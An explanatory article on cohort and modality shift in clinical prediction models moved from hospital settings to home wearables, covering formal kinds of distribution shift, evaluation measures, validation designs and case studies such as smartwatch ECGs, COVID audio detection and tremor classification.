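# Cohort and modality shift in clinical prediction models moved from clinic to home

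## What changes when a prediction model leaves the clinic

A clinical prediction model is a rule or trained program that turns patient data into a diagnosis, a classification or a risk. Developers often build these models on data from a controlled setting, which is a hospital, clinic or laboratory where staff choose the patients, fit the sensors and direct the activity. The same kind of model now also runs on data from smartwatches, adhesive patches and phones in free-living conditions, which means ordinary life at home or outdoors, with no staff present and no prescribed activity. The data used to train a model are its source, and the data it later processes are its target. Any difference between the two in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes is a distribution shift. Such a shift can reduce accuracy, occasionally to chance, as happened when a hospital infection model was run on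 wearable data.

### One heart reading, followed home

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In a hospital, staff fix electrodes to the limbs and chest of a patient who lies still, and the machine records twelve leads, each a different view of the heartbeat. *Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* (Stump, Brügger and Badertscher, 2026) describes the smartwatch version. One electrode on the back of the watch touches the wrist, the wearer puts a finger of the other hand on a second electrode, and the watch records a single lead for 30 to 40 seconds. Software then labels the recording "sinus rhythm" (the normal rhythm), "atrial fibrillation" (a common irregular rhythm that can lead to stroke) or "inconclusive". Between recordings, most watches can only follow the pulse by photoplethysmography, an optical method that tracks blood volume in the small vessels of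 the skin, not electrical activity.

The population usually changes too. Hospital patients tend to get an ECG because somebody suspects a problem, whereas smartwatch data come from people who bought a watch. In three industry-sponsored smartwatch studies with participants in the hundreds of thousands, only 1.8% to 12.1% were aged 65 or over, although older people carry most of the risk of atrial fibrillation.

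Home ECG devices differ from hospital machines in more than the number of leads. Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer...*, ran hospital-trained models on recordings from a handheld device and an adhesive patch. They list electrode placement, consumer-grade hardware and noise from unsupervised recording as further differences that occur together. Developers who lack device recordings sometimes use lead I from a hospital ECG as a stand-in for a watch recording. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) does this, but notes that such a lead is only a proxy and lacks the motion artefacts that real devices pick up.

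Moving a model from clinic to home also changes what the person is doing while being measured. *Associating Physical Function and Capacity Tests to Free-Living Sensor Data*, by Caramaschi, Ghezzi and colleagues, describes the move in four steps, using tests such as the six-minute walk. First, the patient takes a supervised test in the clinic, usually without sensors. Next, the clinic adds sensors, and then the patient repeats the test at home without a supervisor. In the last step there is no test, only passive recording of whatever the person happens to do. This last step also changes what is measured, because a walk test measures capacity, which is what someone can do when asked, while passive recording measures performance, which is what they actually do. A fit person who spends the week at a desk will score high on capacity and low on performance.

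At home, patients have to wear the device and start recordings themselves, so the amount of data varies. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, 20 participants sent in watch ECGs on an average of 35.8% of days in the year after a procedure to stop the arrhythmia. Each sent between 4 and 453 recordings. The gaps are also not random. In the trial reported in *Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation*, patients more often transmitted recordings that the watch had labelled atrial fibrillation, high-rate or inconclusive than those it had labelled sinus rhythm. The output of the watch's own model therefore helped to determine which data the clinic received.

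Finally, scoring a model requires a reference standard, the measurement or judgement that counts as the truth. For a watch strip, that is usually a physician's later reading. Stump and colleagues cite a comparison of five devices in which the software returned 17 to 26% of strips as inconclusive, though cardiologists could interpret 95% of those. Hours without a strip have no reference standard. The choice of standard also matters, as two of the ablation patients show. One spent 0.12% of a 24-hour Holter recording (a portable continuous ECG) in atrial fibrillation, yet the watch found the arrhythmia on 9.6% of monitored days over the year. The other spent the entire Holter recording in atrial fibrillation, but the watch found it on only 1.4% of monitored days. The two measurements rank the patients in opposite order, though neither is wrong, because one samples a day and the other a year.

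### Three formal kinds of shift, and their causes

Write x for the inputs (the trace, perhaps with age and sex) and y for the outcome (atrial fibrillation or not). A dataset is then a sample from a joint distribution, which factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. The definitions of covariate and prevalence shift here follow *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025).

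- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. Wearers at home climb stairs, so fast heart rates turn up more often, but any given trace carries the same risk as before.
- Prevalence shift, also known as label shift or prior probability shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. Atrial fibrillation is rarer among watch owners than on a cardiology ward, but it looks the same on the trace when it occurs.
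- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes, so the same trace implies a different risk. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives two possible reasons in a study of colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver: standards of care differ between centres, and unrecorded factors such as genomic alterations are commoner in some cohorts.

Covariate and prevalence shift are easy to confuse because a change in p(y) generally changes p(x) too. By Bayes' theorem, prevalence shift also changes p(y | x), multiplying the odds of disease at every reading by the same factor. Suppose 10% of the source patients have atrial fibrillation and 1% of the home wearers do. The prior odds fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. A trace that meant a 50% risk in hospital (odds of 1:1) now means a risk of about 8% (odds of 1:11). Dividing the odds by 11 corrects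 every prediction in this case, but a single factor can't correct a more general concept shift, since the risk can rise for some readings and fall for others.

Causal direction is a rough guide to which assumption fits. Covariate shift is typical when the inputs cause the outcome, as when a model predicts heart disease from smoking. Prevalence shift is typical when the outcome causes the inputs, as when a model detects atrial fibrillation from the irregular trace it produces.

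Cohort shift (a change in who is measured), modality shift (a change in the sensor, its placement or its signal processing) and free-living conditions are causes, and they don't map one-to-one onto the formal kinds. Any of them can move any of the factors, as these examples illustrate:

| Cause | Change in inputs, p(x) | Change in prevalence, p(y) | Change in what a reading implies |
|---|---|---|---|
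| Cohort | Fewer home wearers have conduction defects, so wide heartbeats are rarer | Atrial fibrillation is rarer among watch owners than among cardiology patients | Many hospital patients take drugs that slow the heart, so a pulse of 90 is more worrying in them |
| Modality | A patch records a lead that matches none of the standard twelve | A patch worn for weeks catches brief episodes that a short ECG misses, so more people count as cases | A watch that underestimates the QT interval (the time the lower chambers take to contract and recover electrically) makes a borderline reading riskier |
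| Free-living conditions | Arm movement adds noise that a resting trace lacks | People record when they feel palpitations, so arrhythmia is commoner among strips than among hours of life | Movement goes with stress in a speaking test and with routine work on a ward |

*When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows* (Kwon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares three public datasets recorded with the same model of wristband. It measures how well the jerkiness of wrist movement alone separates stress from non-stress, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jerkiness scored 0.828 in WESAD, a laboratory dataset in which people stood and spoke during the stressful task. It scored 0.481 in Stress-Predict, where the stressful tasks were largely seated, and 0.590 among hospital nurses at work.

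A single cause can also produce several shifts at once. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) analyses changes in clinical practice that affect what staff record and when. These changes alter both the distribution of the recorded inputs and their relationship to the outcome, even if the patients and their disease stay the same. Irregular wear time at home alters both in the same way. *AutoAdapt* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes in population, sensors and acquisition as changes in inputs alone. That classification makes a correction easier to build, but is probably too narrow for the home.

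### How to score a model

*Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* reports 86% sensitivity and 94% specificity for smartwatch algorithms in a meta-analysis. If a watch with that accuracy checked 1,000 people, 100 of whom had atrial fibrillation, it would correctly flag 86 people, wrongly flag 54, miss 14 cases and correctly clear 846.

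| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cases that the model flags | 86 / 100 = 0.86 |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the model clears | 846 / 900 = 0.94 |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who are cases | 86 / 140 = 0.61 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value | 2 × 86 / (2 × 86 + 54 + 14) = 0.72 |
| Cohen's kappa | (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | (0.932 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) = 0.68 |
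| AUROC | Probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case | At 0.90, the case scores higher in 90 of 100 such pairs |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur | Of 100 people given a 20% risk, about 20 have the disease |

Chance agreement in kappa is the proportion of people that two independent raters would be expected to classify the same way. If one rater flags 14% of people and the other flags 10%, chance agreement is 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.90 = 0.788.

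If prevalence falls to 1%, with 100 cases among 10,000 people, and the watch keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, false alarms rise to 594. Positive predictive value drops to 0.13, F1 to 0.22 and kappa to 0.21. Comparing F1 or kappa between clinic and home therefore mixes up the model's accuracy with the disease rate. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that a sound measure should have its best expected value when the predicted probabilities are correct, and should either be purely statistical or properly weigh the consequences of errors. Of the 32 measures they examined, only F1 fails both criteria.

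AUROC can stay the same when calibration fails because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 leaves its AUROC at 0.91, but the model would then advise against advanced surgery for women who almost certainly have cancer. A prevalence shift has a similar but milder effect. It multiplies the true odds at every reading by the same factor, which preserves the order but makes every predicted risk wrong.

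The same split between discrimination and calibration occurs in real data. *Clinical, endoscopic, and pathological features of synchronous multiple early-stage colorectal cancer* describes a model whose AUROC was 0.748 in internal validation and 0.864 in a separate cohort. Calibration in that cohort was poor. The slope of 1.61 and intercept of 3.53 imply that a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to a true risk of about 23%. The cohort had only 16 cases, so these figures are imprecise.

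Decision thresholds can fail in the same way, even when a model still ranks recordings well. In tests by Coppola and colleagues, one hospital-trained model, ECG-JEPA, had an AUROC of 0.876 for atrial fibrillation on handheld recordings. With a threshold chosen on twelve-lead hospital recordings, however, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was about 50%, no better than chance. A threshold chosen on hospital recordings reduced to lead I raised it to 79.9%.

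### Three kinds of test

Many older studies of activity recognition split their recordings at random, so the same person appeared in both training and test data. *HARENA* (2026) reports that removing this overlap lowers accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The usual remedy is leave-one-subject-out testing, which holds out each person in turn, trains on everyone else in the dataset, and averages the results. Leave-one-dataset-out testing does the same with whole datasets. External validation tests a finished model, without changing it, on data collected separately from another place, time or setting.

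Leave-one-subject-out validation gives little evidence of how a model will perform at home, because only the person changes. Kwon and colleagues point out that the new person still faces the same kind of stressor, wears the same device configuration and has their data labeled under the same scheme. *The Use of Machine Learning to Estimate Ground Reaction Forces During Running* makes the same point about running studies, where training and test data often share instruments, protocol and surroundings.

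*Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories* (Santos, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three increasingly strict tests of models that estimate the force under a person's feet from motion-capture markers. The models are scored by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. With random splits, one model reached 0.791 on walking and sport and 0.790 on lifting patients. With subjects held out, it reached 0.727 and 0.648. Training in one laboratory and testing in the other, which Santos and colleagues call a stress test, gave an R² below zero in both directions. The datasets had 6 and 10 subjects and differed in task, hardware, markers and population, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

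Evidence from larger samples supports testing models on whole held-out datasets. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, used 103,438 ECGs from five sources. Random splits of four pooled sources overestimated AUROC on the fifth by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the model. Leaving out one source at a time gave estimates with an average error between −0.03 and 0.004, although the error for any single source could still be large. But all five sources contained only twelve-lead clinical recordings. This kind of test, like external validation at a second hospital, estimates performance at a new hospital. It can estimate performance at home only if the held-out data come from there.

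A logistic regression for detecting stress scored an AUROC of 0.876 on held-out subjects from WESAD. When trained on both WESAD and Stress-Predict and tested on nurses during real shifts, it scored 0.541, with a 95% interval of 0.423 to 0.656 that includes chance. The nurses' labels came from surveys at the end of the shift, so inaccurate labels may explain part of the drop.

Prediction models don't always lose much accuracy outside the laboratory. In *Physics-informed hierarchical transformer for wearable sensor-based gait fatigue assessment*, a model that detects fatigue in runners was 89.2% accurate on held-out subjects and 87.6% accurate on 15 new runners on an outdoor track, while kappa fell from 0.865 to 0.846. The new runners wore the same sensor configuration and followed the same exhaustion protocol, so the outdoor test kept most of the controlled conditions.

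## Cohort shift: different patients, different disease rates

Moving a prediction model from a hospital to people's homes changes the population it is used on, which can make its predictions worse even if the sensor and recording conditions stay the same. The disease may be rarer at home, people who have it may be less ill, and people who don't may have fewer other conditions. Recruitment for the source data may also have made the outcome correlate with something irrelevant, such as age or the reason for taking a test, and that correlation may not hold elsewhere. If only the prevalence changes, one line of arithmetic corrects the predictions exactly. Changes in severity or recruitment have no such correction, and they often accompany a change in prevalence.

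### Lower prevalence

Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests 1,000 people in a specialist clinic, where 40% have the disease, and 1,000 people at home, where 2% do.

| | Clinic, 40% prevalence | Home, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 360 of 400 | 18 of 20 |
| Non-cases flagged | 60 of 600 | 98 of 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 360 / 420 = 86% | 18 / 116 = 16% |
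| Share of cleared people who are non-cases | 540 / 580 = 93% | 882 / 884 = 99.8% |

The model separates cases from non-cases as well at home as it did in the clinic, but non-cases outnumber cases by 49 to 1 at home, compared with 1.5 to 1 in the clinic. The model wrongly flags 10% of non-cases, so at home its false alarms far outnumber the cases it finds, while its negative results become more reliable.

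If the model outputs a risk, Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

odds of disease given x = [p(x | case) / p(x | non-case)] × prevalence odds

Here the prevalence odds are the prevalence divided by one minus the prevalence. Pure prevalence shift leaves the term in square brackets, the likelihood ratio, unchanged. Only the prevalence odds differ between source and target, so:

target odds = source odds × (target prevalence odds / source prevalence odds)

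In the example, the prevalence odds are 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667 in the clinic and 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 at home, a home-to-clinic ratio of 0.0306. A predicted risk of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. Multiplying by 0.0306 gives odds of 0.0714, which is a risk of 0.0714 / 1.0714 = 6.7%.

A clinician who wants an alarm only when the true risk is at least 50% would have to set the uncorrected model's threshold at 97%. A logistic regression adds a constant (the intercept) to a weighted sum of the inputs to get the logarithm of the odds, so correcting the model only requires subtracting 3.49 from the intercept.

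### When the prevalence correction is invalid

The formula fails if cases or non-cases look different in the two populations, because the likelihood ratio then changes as well. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) provides figures for checking the formula on real patients. Debray and colleagues built a logistic regression for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, from 1,295 primary-care patients. It uses seven patient characteristics and the result of a D-dimer test, a blood test for fragments of dissolved clot. They then applied the model to three other samples and used the outcomes there to estimate how far the intercept was off. The fourth column below applies the prevalence formula to the paper's rounded prevalences.

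| Sample | Prevalence of clots | Abnormal D-dimer | Intercept change from the formula | Intercept change estimated from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, primary care | 22% | 69% | – | – |
| Primary care, 791 patients | 16% | 72% | −0.39 | −0.52 |
| Primary care, 1,028 patients | 13% | 46% | −0.64 | −0.05 |
| Secondary care, 1,756 patients | 23% | 52% | +0.06 | +0.64 |

The formula works only in the sample of 791, where it agrees with the estimate given the standard error of 0.11. Even there, prevalence may not be all that changed. With fewer clots, abnormal D-dimer results should have been slightly less common, but they were slightly more common. Some unrecorded factor may have lowered everyone's risk instead. Adjusting the intercept is also appropriate in that case, but the ratio of prevalence odds then gives only the approximate size of the adjustment.

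In the sample of 1,028, far fewer patients had an abnormal D-dimer, so the model already predicted lower risks, and those risks were about right on average. This resembles covariate shift. Applying the correction formula would have nearly halved the predicted odds, making the predicted risks too low on average.

In the secondary-care sample, prevalence was almost the same as in the source, so the formula would have left the predictions nearly unchanged, but the odds needed multiplying by about 1.9, which turns a predicted 10% into about 17%. Debray and colleagues suggest that important predictors missing from the model influenced its performance there. Similar disease rates are therefore poor evidence that two populations are alike. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* points out that groups that differ greatly in prevalence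 may also differ in case mix (the mix of patient characteristics and severity).

Even under a true prevalence shift, the formula works only if the source predictions are well calibrated and both prevalences are correct. The source prevalence must be the one in the training data, so a developer who trained on equal numbers of cases and non-cases must enter 50%, whatever the rate on the ward. The target prevalence is often the hardest to get, and study design can distort it. *Machine learning COVID-19 detection from wearables* warns against testing a model only on the days around an infection, which raises the incidence to unrealistic levels, and against leaving out participants who always test negative.

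Developers who have several source studies need not assume a single source population. *A framework for developing, implementing and evaluating clinical prediction models* (Debray, 2013) fits a separate intercept for each study and uses these to guide the choice of intercept for a population that none of the studies covers. Once outcomes from patients at home are available, developers can estimate the intercept directly.

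### Milder cases and healthier non-cases

Sensitivity is an average over all the cases in a sample, and specificity is an average over all the non-cases. Each can change when the mix of patients in its group changes, even if the model performs the same as before on each kind of patient. Epidemiologists call this the spectrum effect, or spectrum bias.

A hypothetical model detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. Among people without the disease, it correctly clears 95% of those who are otherwise healthy but only 80% of those with a comorbidity (another illness) that disturbs the signal.

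| | Hospital | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are severe | 80% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88 | 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67 |
| Share of non-cases with the comorbidity | 50% | 10% |
| Specificity | 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875 | 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.935 |

At home the model misses 33% of cases instead of 12%, but wrongly flags 6.5% of non-cases instead of 12.5%. A developer who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the model had improved. The prevalence correction can't fix this because it adjusts the odds of disease by the same factor for every patient. At home, a flag is about 1.5 times stronger as evidence of disease, while an all-clear is about 2.6 times weaker as evidence against it, so the two results need different factors.

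Selzam, Häring and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *Signal-based differentiation of essential and dystonic tremor*. They recorded hand tremor with accelerometers, which are motion sensors. Essential tremor is usually a regular shaking of both arms, while dystonic tremor occurs in a body part affected by dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contraction. At the hospital in Graz, the best classifier separated the two with 90.2% accuracy. Selzam and colleagues then kept the same hospital and method but widened the definition of a case, adding 14 patients to the dystonic group who had dystonia in one part of the body and tremor in another. The best accuracy fell to 81.0%.

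### Why AUROC moves when the model is right

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence as such, which makes it a popular way to compare a model's performance across populations. But it depends on how widely patients' risks are spread. A model can rank patients easily if some are at very high risk and others at very low risk. If all patients have nearly the same risk, even a model that predicts each patient's risk exactly will do little better than chance.

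Suppose half the patients in a clinic have a true risk of 10% and half have 50%, while at home half have 25% and half have 35%. Prevalence is 30% in both places, and the model gives every person exactly the right risk. In the clinic, 200 people would include 60 cases (10 in the low-risk half and 50 in the high-risk half) and 140 non-cases (90 and 50), which gives 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of a case and a non-case. The case has the higher risk in 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs, and the two tie in 3,400, which count half. AUROC is therefore (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74. The same calculation for the home population gives 0.56. AUROC is lower at home because the patients' risks are closer together, and retraining the model on home data with the same inputs wouldn't help.

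This calculation uses only predicted risks, not observed outcomes. *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (van Klaveren and colleagues, 2016) uses it to define model-based concordance, the AUROC that a model should have in a given sample if its predicted risks are correct. The paper also defines the measure for survival data, where patients have different follow-up times. The change in model-based concordance between the source and the target is the part of the change in AUROC that comes from a narrower or wider case mix. In the example, model-based concordance falls from 0.74 to 0.56. If the AUROC measured from home outcomes were also 0.56, case mix would explain the whole loss. If it were 0.51, the model's coefficients would probably be wrong for home patients too. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative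 ability in patient clusters* explains a second version, the calibrated model-based concordance, which first refits the predictions to the target outcomes so that it also accounts for wrong coefficients.

Debray and colleagues measure how much two samples differ before judging the model's accuracy. One tool is a membership model, a logistic regression that uses the original model's inputs and the outcome to predict which sample a person came from. If its AUROC is near 0.5, the samples are nearly indistinguishable, and a good validation result shows only that the original model's performance can be reproduced in similar people. A higher AUROC means the result is evidence about transportability, which is how the model performs in different people. The other tool compares the mean and standard deviation of the original model's predicted log-odds between the samples. A larger standard deviation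 means a wider case mix, so they expect the original model to have a higher AUROC.

The clot model mostly follows this pattern. Its AUROC was 0.79 in the source. In the sample of 791, it was 0.76, the spread of predictions was almost identical to the source, and the membership model could barely distinguish the two groups (0.56). The other two samples were easier to distinguish from the source (0.71 and 0.68) and had a wider spread of predictions, and the clot model's AUROC rose to 0.82 in primary care and 0.85 in secondary care. The model ranked patients best in the secondary-care sample, but it also underestimated risk most seriously there. Case mix probably doesn't explain all of the rise in secondary care, since the calibration slope of 1.12 suggests that the inputs were also somewhat more informative than in the source.

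Moving a model from clinic to home can raise or lower its AUROC. If everyone who buys a monitor is middle-aged and moderately healthy, their risks will be similar and AUROC will fall. If the users range from healthy students to people with heart failure, AUROC may rise because the students are easy to rank below the patients. A high AUROC in such a group may give little information about the model's performance on people for whom the decision is difficult. Nieboer, Van Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing discriminative performance at external validation of clinical prediction models*, conclude that researchers can't interpret an external AUROC correctly until they have separated the effects of case mix and wrong coefficients. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, propose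 standardising the validation samples to do this.

### Recruitment that supplies a false clue

The way a study recruits people can create a link between the outcome and an irrelevant feature. Suppose researchers recruit cases from a cardiology ward and non-cases from hospital staff, so that 80% of the cases but only 20% of the non-cases are over 65. A model that detects only whether someone is over 65 will have an AUROC of 0.80. It will score 0.5 on people who are all about the same age. Splitting the original data into training and test sets won't reveal the problem, because both sets contain the same link between age and outcome.

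This happened on a large scale with attempts to detect COVID-19 from sound. By July 2022, researchers had published 93 papers on the idea, and 44 of them reported an AUROC or F1 above 0.90. In a much larger test, part of the UK government's pandemic response, 67,842 volunteers in England read out a sentence, exhaled sharply and coughed into a phone or computer between March 2021 and March 2022. All had taken a laboratory PCR test for the virus, and 23,514 were positive. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.846 on people held out at random.

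Many of the volunteers came from the national testing service, where people usually took a test because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, and a higher proportion of them tested negative. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among the volunteers, much higher than the 0.15 in an illustrative random sample with 2% prevalence. Infection and symptoms both affected who enrolled, which strengthened the association between them among those who did. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. A classifier could therefore score well by detecting any audible symptom, whether or not infection produced a distinctive sound.

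To test this, the researchers built a matched test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people for each combination of age, gender and symptoms. AUROC fell to 0.619 (95% interval 0.594 to 0.644). Training on matched data as well raised it only to 0.635. Further analysis, though inconclusive, suggested that some of the remaining accuracy came from other unmeasured differences, perhaps in the recording environment.

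The matched result doesn't estimate how the classifier would perform in use, because infection does cause coughs and a screening tool may legitimately use them. The researchers therefore also assembled a test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. On this set, the audio classifier scored 0.733, a model that used only a symptom questionnaire, age and gender scored 0.757, and the two combined scored 0.787. So audio retained moderate accuracy outside the biased sample, but most of what it detected was information that people could report themselves.

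Accuracy stayed inflated in two apparently demanding tests because the held-out data came from the same recruitment process as the training data. One test held out people with particular locations, ethnicities and first languages, and the other held out everyone who joined after late November 2021. When the researchers used another team's dataset for testing, the audio classifier scored 0.68 and the symptom model 0.81.

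### What happens in tests across cohorts

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to validate a model in the population and setting where they plan to use it, but few do. The systematic review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covered 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Of these, 17 tested their models at another institution or in another region, four used an independent external cohort, and 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test.

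Good average calibration across many cohorts can hide large errors in individual ones. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* examines a model for patients who have had a brain haemorrhage from a burst aneurysm. The calibration intercept averaged −0.06 across the cohorts, close to the ideal of zero. In one cohort it was −1.40, so a predicted 50% corresponded to a true rate of about 20%, while in several others calibration was excellent. Validation in a single cohort could therefore have made the model look either badly or very well calibrated. The model's ranking of patients was more reliable than its calibration. In five cohorts the membership model had an AUROC above 0.80, so these patients clearly differed from the rest, but the haemorrhage model still separated high-risk from low-risk patients well.

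Predicting who will respond to treatment has proved harder. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. All five used the same symptom scale and measured outcomes at four weeks. The trials covered adults in a first episode, two groups of adults with chronic illness, older adults and teenagers. The models used 217 baseline variables to predict which of 1,513 patients would meet the criteria for remission.

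| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Balanced accuracy (0.50 at chance) depends on a threshold, so the different remission rates (from 24% of older adults to 47% of first-episode patients) might have lowered it even if the model still ranked patients just as well. But Chekroud and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted the change in symptoms as a continuous score, so remission rates probably don't explain the whole drop in performance. They suggest three other explanations: the patients may differ too much between trials, the trials may not have collected the right data, or outcomes may depend on details of recruitment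 and treatment that don't vary within a trial.

Accuracy fell by 0.12 between training patients and held-out patients in the same trial, but by only 0.06 between held-out patients and patients in other trials. The larger drop comes from overfitting, in which a model fits random noise in its training data, and it would occur without any cohort shift. The models had found only a weak signal, and it didn't carry over to other trials. Pooling four trials exposed the models to more varied patients but didn't improve performance.

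These trials compared one controlled setting with another. *A cross-study Analysis of Wearable Datasets...* (Kasl, Soltani and colleagues, 2024) compared four studies that each followed thousands of people with wearable devices. It first used a standard multiple regression to estimate how resting heart rate varies with age, and the results conflicted between datasets. A model that learns the normal heart rate for a given age could therefore learn a different norm from each study.

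They then trained a common type of model for three daily prediction tasks: a positive test for a respiratory virus, flu symptoms and fever symptoms. On all three tasks, most models lost accuracy on the other datasets. Kasl and colleagues attribute most of the change to concept shift. Reweighting patients and adjusting for prevalence, two ways to address cohort shift, cannot correct a general concept shift. Concept shift can arise without a biological difference between cohorts. If two studies ask about symptoms in different ways, or if people in one are more likely to take a test, the same reading will go with a different recorded outcome.

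Such differences can appear even between rounds of recruitment for one project. *EmoPhone* (2026) describes an emotion dataset collected from phones and wearables in three waves. It measures how much each feature shifted between waves by a standardised Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. Between the second and third waves, the median distance for wearable physiology was 0.47, the largest of any feature group. The study design, sensor coverage and labels had changed along with the participants, so the differences can't all be attributed to cohort shift.

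Labels are also central to the tremor study by Selzam and colleagues, which included 37 patients with essential tremor and 27 with dystonic tremor from Graz, London and Seville. Using up to eight signal features, the best classifiers were 90.2% accurate in Graz, 71.7% in London and 78.3% in Seville. When the same method used recordings from all three centres together, accuracy was 69.0%, which means that no set of features worked well for all three at once. Accuracy would probably have been lower still if the classifier had been trained in one hospital and tested in another.

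Selzam and colleagues blame inconsistent diagnosis. They processed all recordings the same way, but standard properties of the tremor, such as its frequency, still differed between centres among patients with the same diagnosis. Grouping the recordings by their signals alone produced two stable clusters, one regular and one irregular, which agreed with the doctors' diagnoses only 59% of the time. If specialists in different cities distinguish two diseases differently, a model trained in one city learns the local convention, and its predictions will be counted as errors where they conflict with diagnoses made in another city.

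The fall to 69.0% could have other explanations. Each centre used its own equipment and settings, and specialist hospitals attract different referrals. The accuracies within centres may also be too high. The classifiers used the best few of more than 6,000 features, and selecting from so many can produce high accuracy by chance when there are only a few dozen patients. Pooling the centres enlarges the sample and makes this less likely, so some of the fall might have occurred even if the centres had been identical.

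An earlier multicentre comparison makes diagnosis a more plausible explanation. *Phenotypical differentiation of tremor using time series feature extraction and machine learning* (2025) applied the same kind of analysis to essential tremor and the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The centres again differed noticeably, but the features that separated the two diseases generalised, with an accuracy of 81.8% against 70.4% for an older tremor index. Selzam and colleagues prepared their recordings with the procedure from that study, so differences in recording alone would not easily explain why only one of the two distinctions generalised. Another possibility is that dystonic tremor resembles essential tremor more closely than Parkinson's tremor does.

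## Modality shift: different sensors and signals

A hospital model can fail at home even on the same patients, because a different device takes the measurements. Some modality shifts leave the information intact. For example, if a new sensor adds a constant to every reading, a developer who knows the constant can subtract it. Other shifts destroy information that no later processing can restore. It is hard to tell the two kinds apart in practice, partly because the reference standard often changes along with the sensor. In a home sleep study from Oxford, the change in reference standard may explain much of the apparent loss in performance.

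### What a new sensor does to the readings

In the simplest case, the two sensors are related by

home reading = a × hospital reading + b + noise

where a is a change of scale and b is an offset. Take a reading that averages 0 in people without a disease and 2 in people with it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and equal numbers in both. A threshold of 1 gives 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity, and the AUROC is 0.92. If a new sensor reads 1 unit too high, the AUROC stays at 0.92 because everyone moves up together, but at the old threshold sensitivity becomes 98% and specificity 50%. A sensor that halves every reading does the reverse, with 50% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Anyone who knows a and b can undo either change exactly.

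Sensor noise reduces discrimination and makes a model trained on cleaner data overconfident. If the new sensor adds random error with a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC falls to 0.84, and retraining on single readings can't raise it. At a reading of 3, a model trained on the clean sensor predicts a 98% risk, but the true risk is now 88%. Recalibration can fix this overconfidence. Averaging several readings recovers some of the lost discrimination if their errors are independent, and the mean of four noisy readings has an AUROC of 0.90. Developers can also prepare a model for noise by adding artificial noise during training, as some do for single-lead ECGs.

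*Data Quality Degradation on Prediction Models Generated From Continuous Activity* (2023) simulated this kind of loss. The researchers took a day of heart-rate and step data from 21 healthy volunteers, degraded it in 75 stages, and used it to predict an index of heart fitness. Error stayed stable until noise or missing data reached 20 to 30%. The model became useless at 80% noise or 50% missing data, and at about 35% when noise, missing data and offset were combined. A constant offset alone had no effect at any size.

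These results understate the risk for a model already in use, because the researchers refitted their model to every degraded dataset, so it could learn each new offset. A released model keeps its old thresholds, so an offset can ruin its decisions, as in the example above. The fitness model also had little accuracy to lose, since its error on clean data was 0.079, compared with 0.085 for guessing the average.

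| Change | Example | What software can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Offset or scale | A sensor reads 1 unit too high | Everything, once someone has measured the constants |
| Noise | Poor contact with the skin | Calibration, but not the precision of a single reading |
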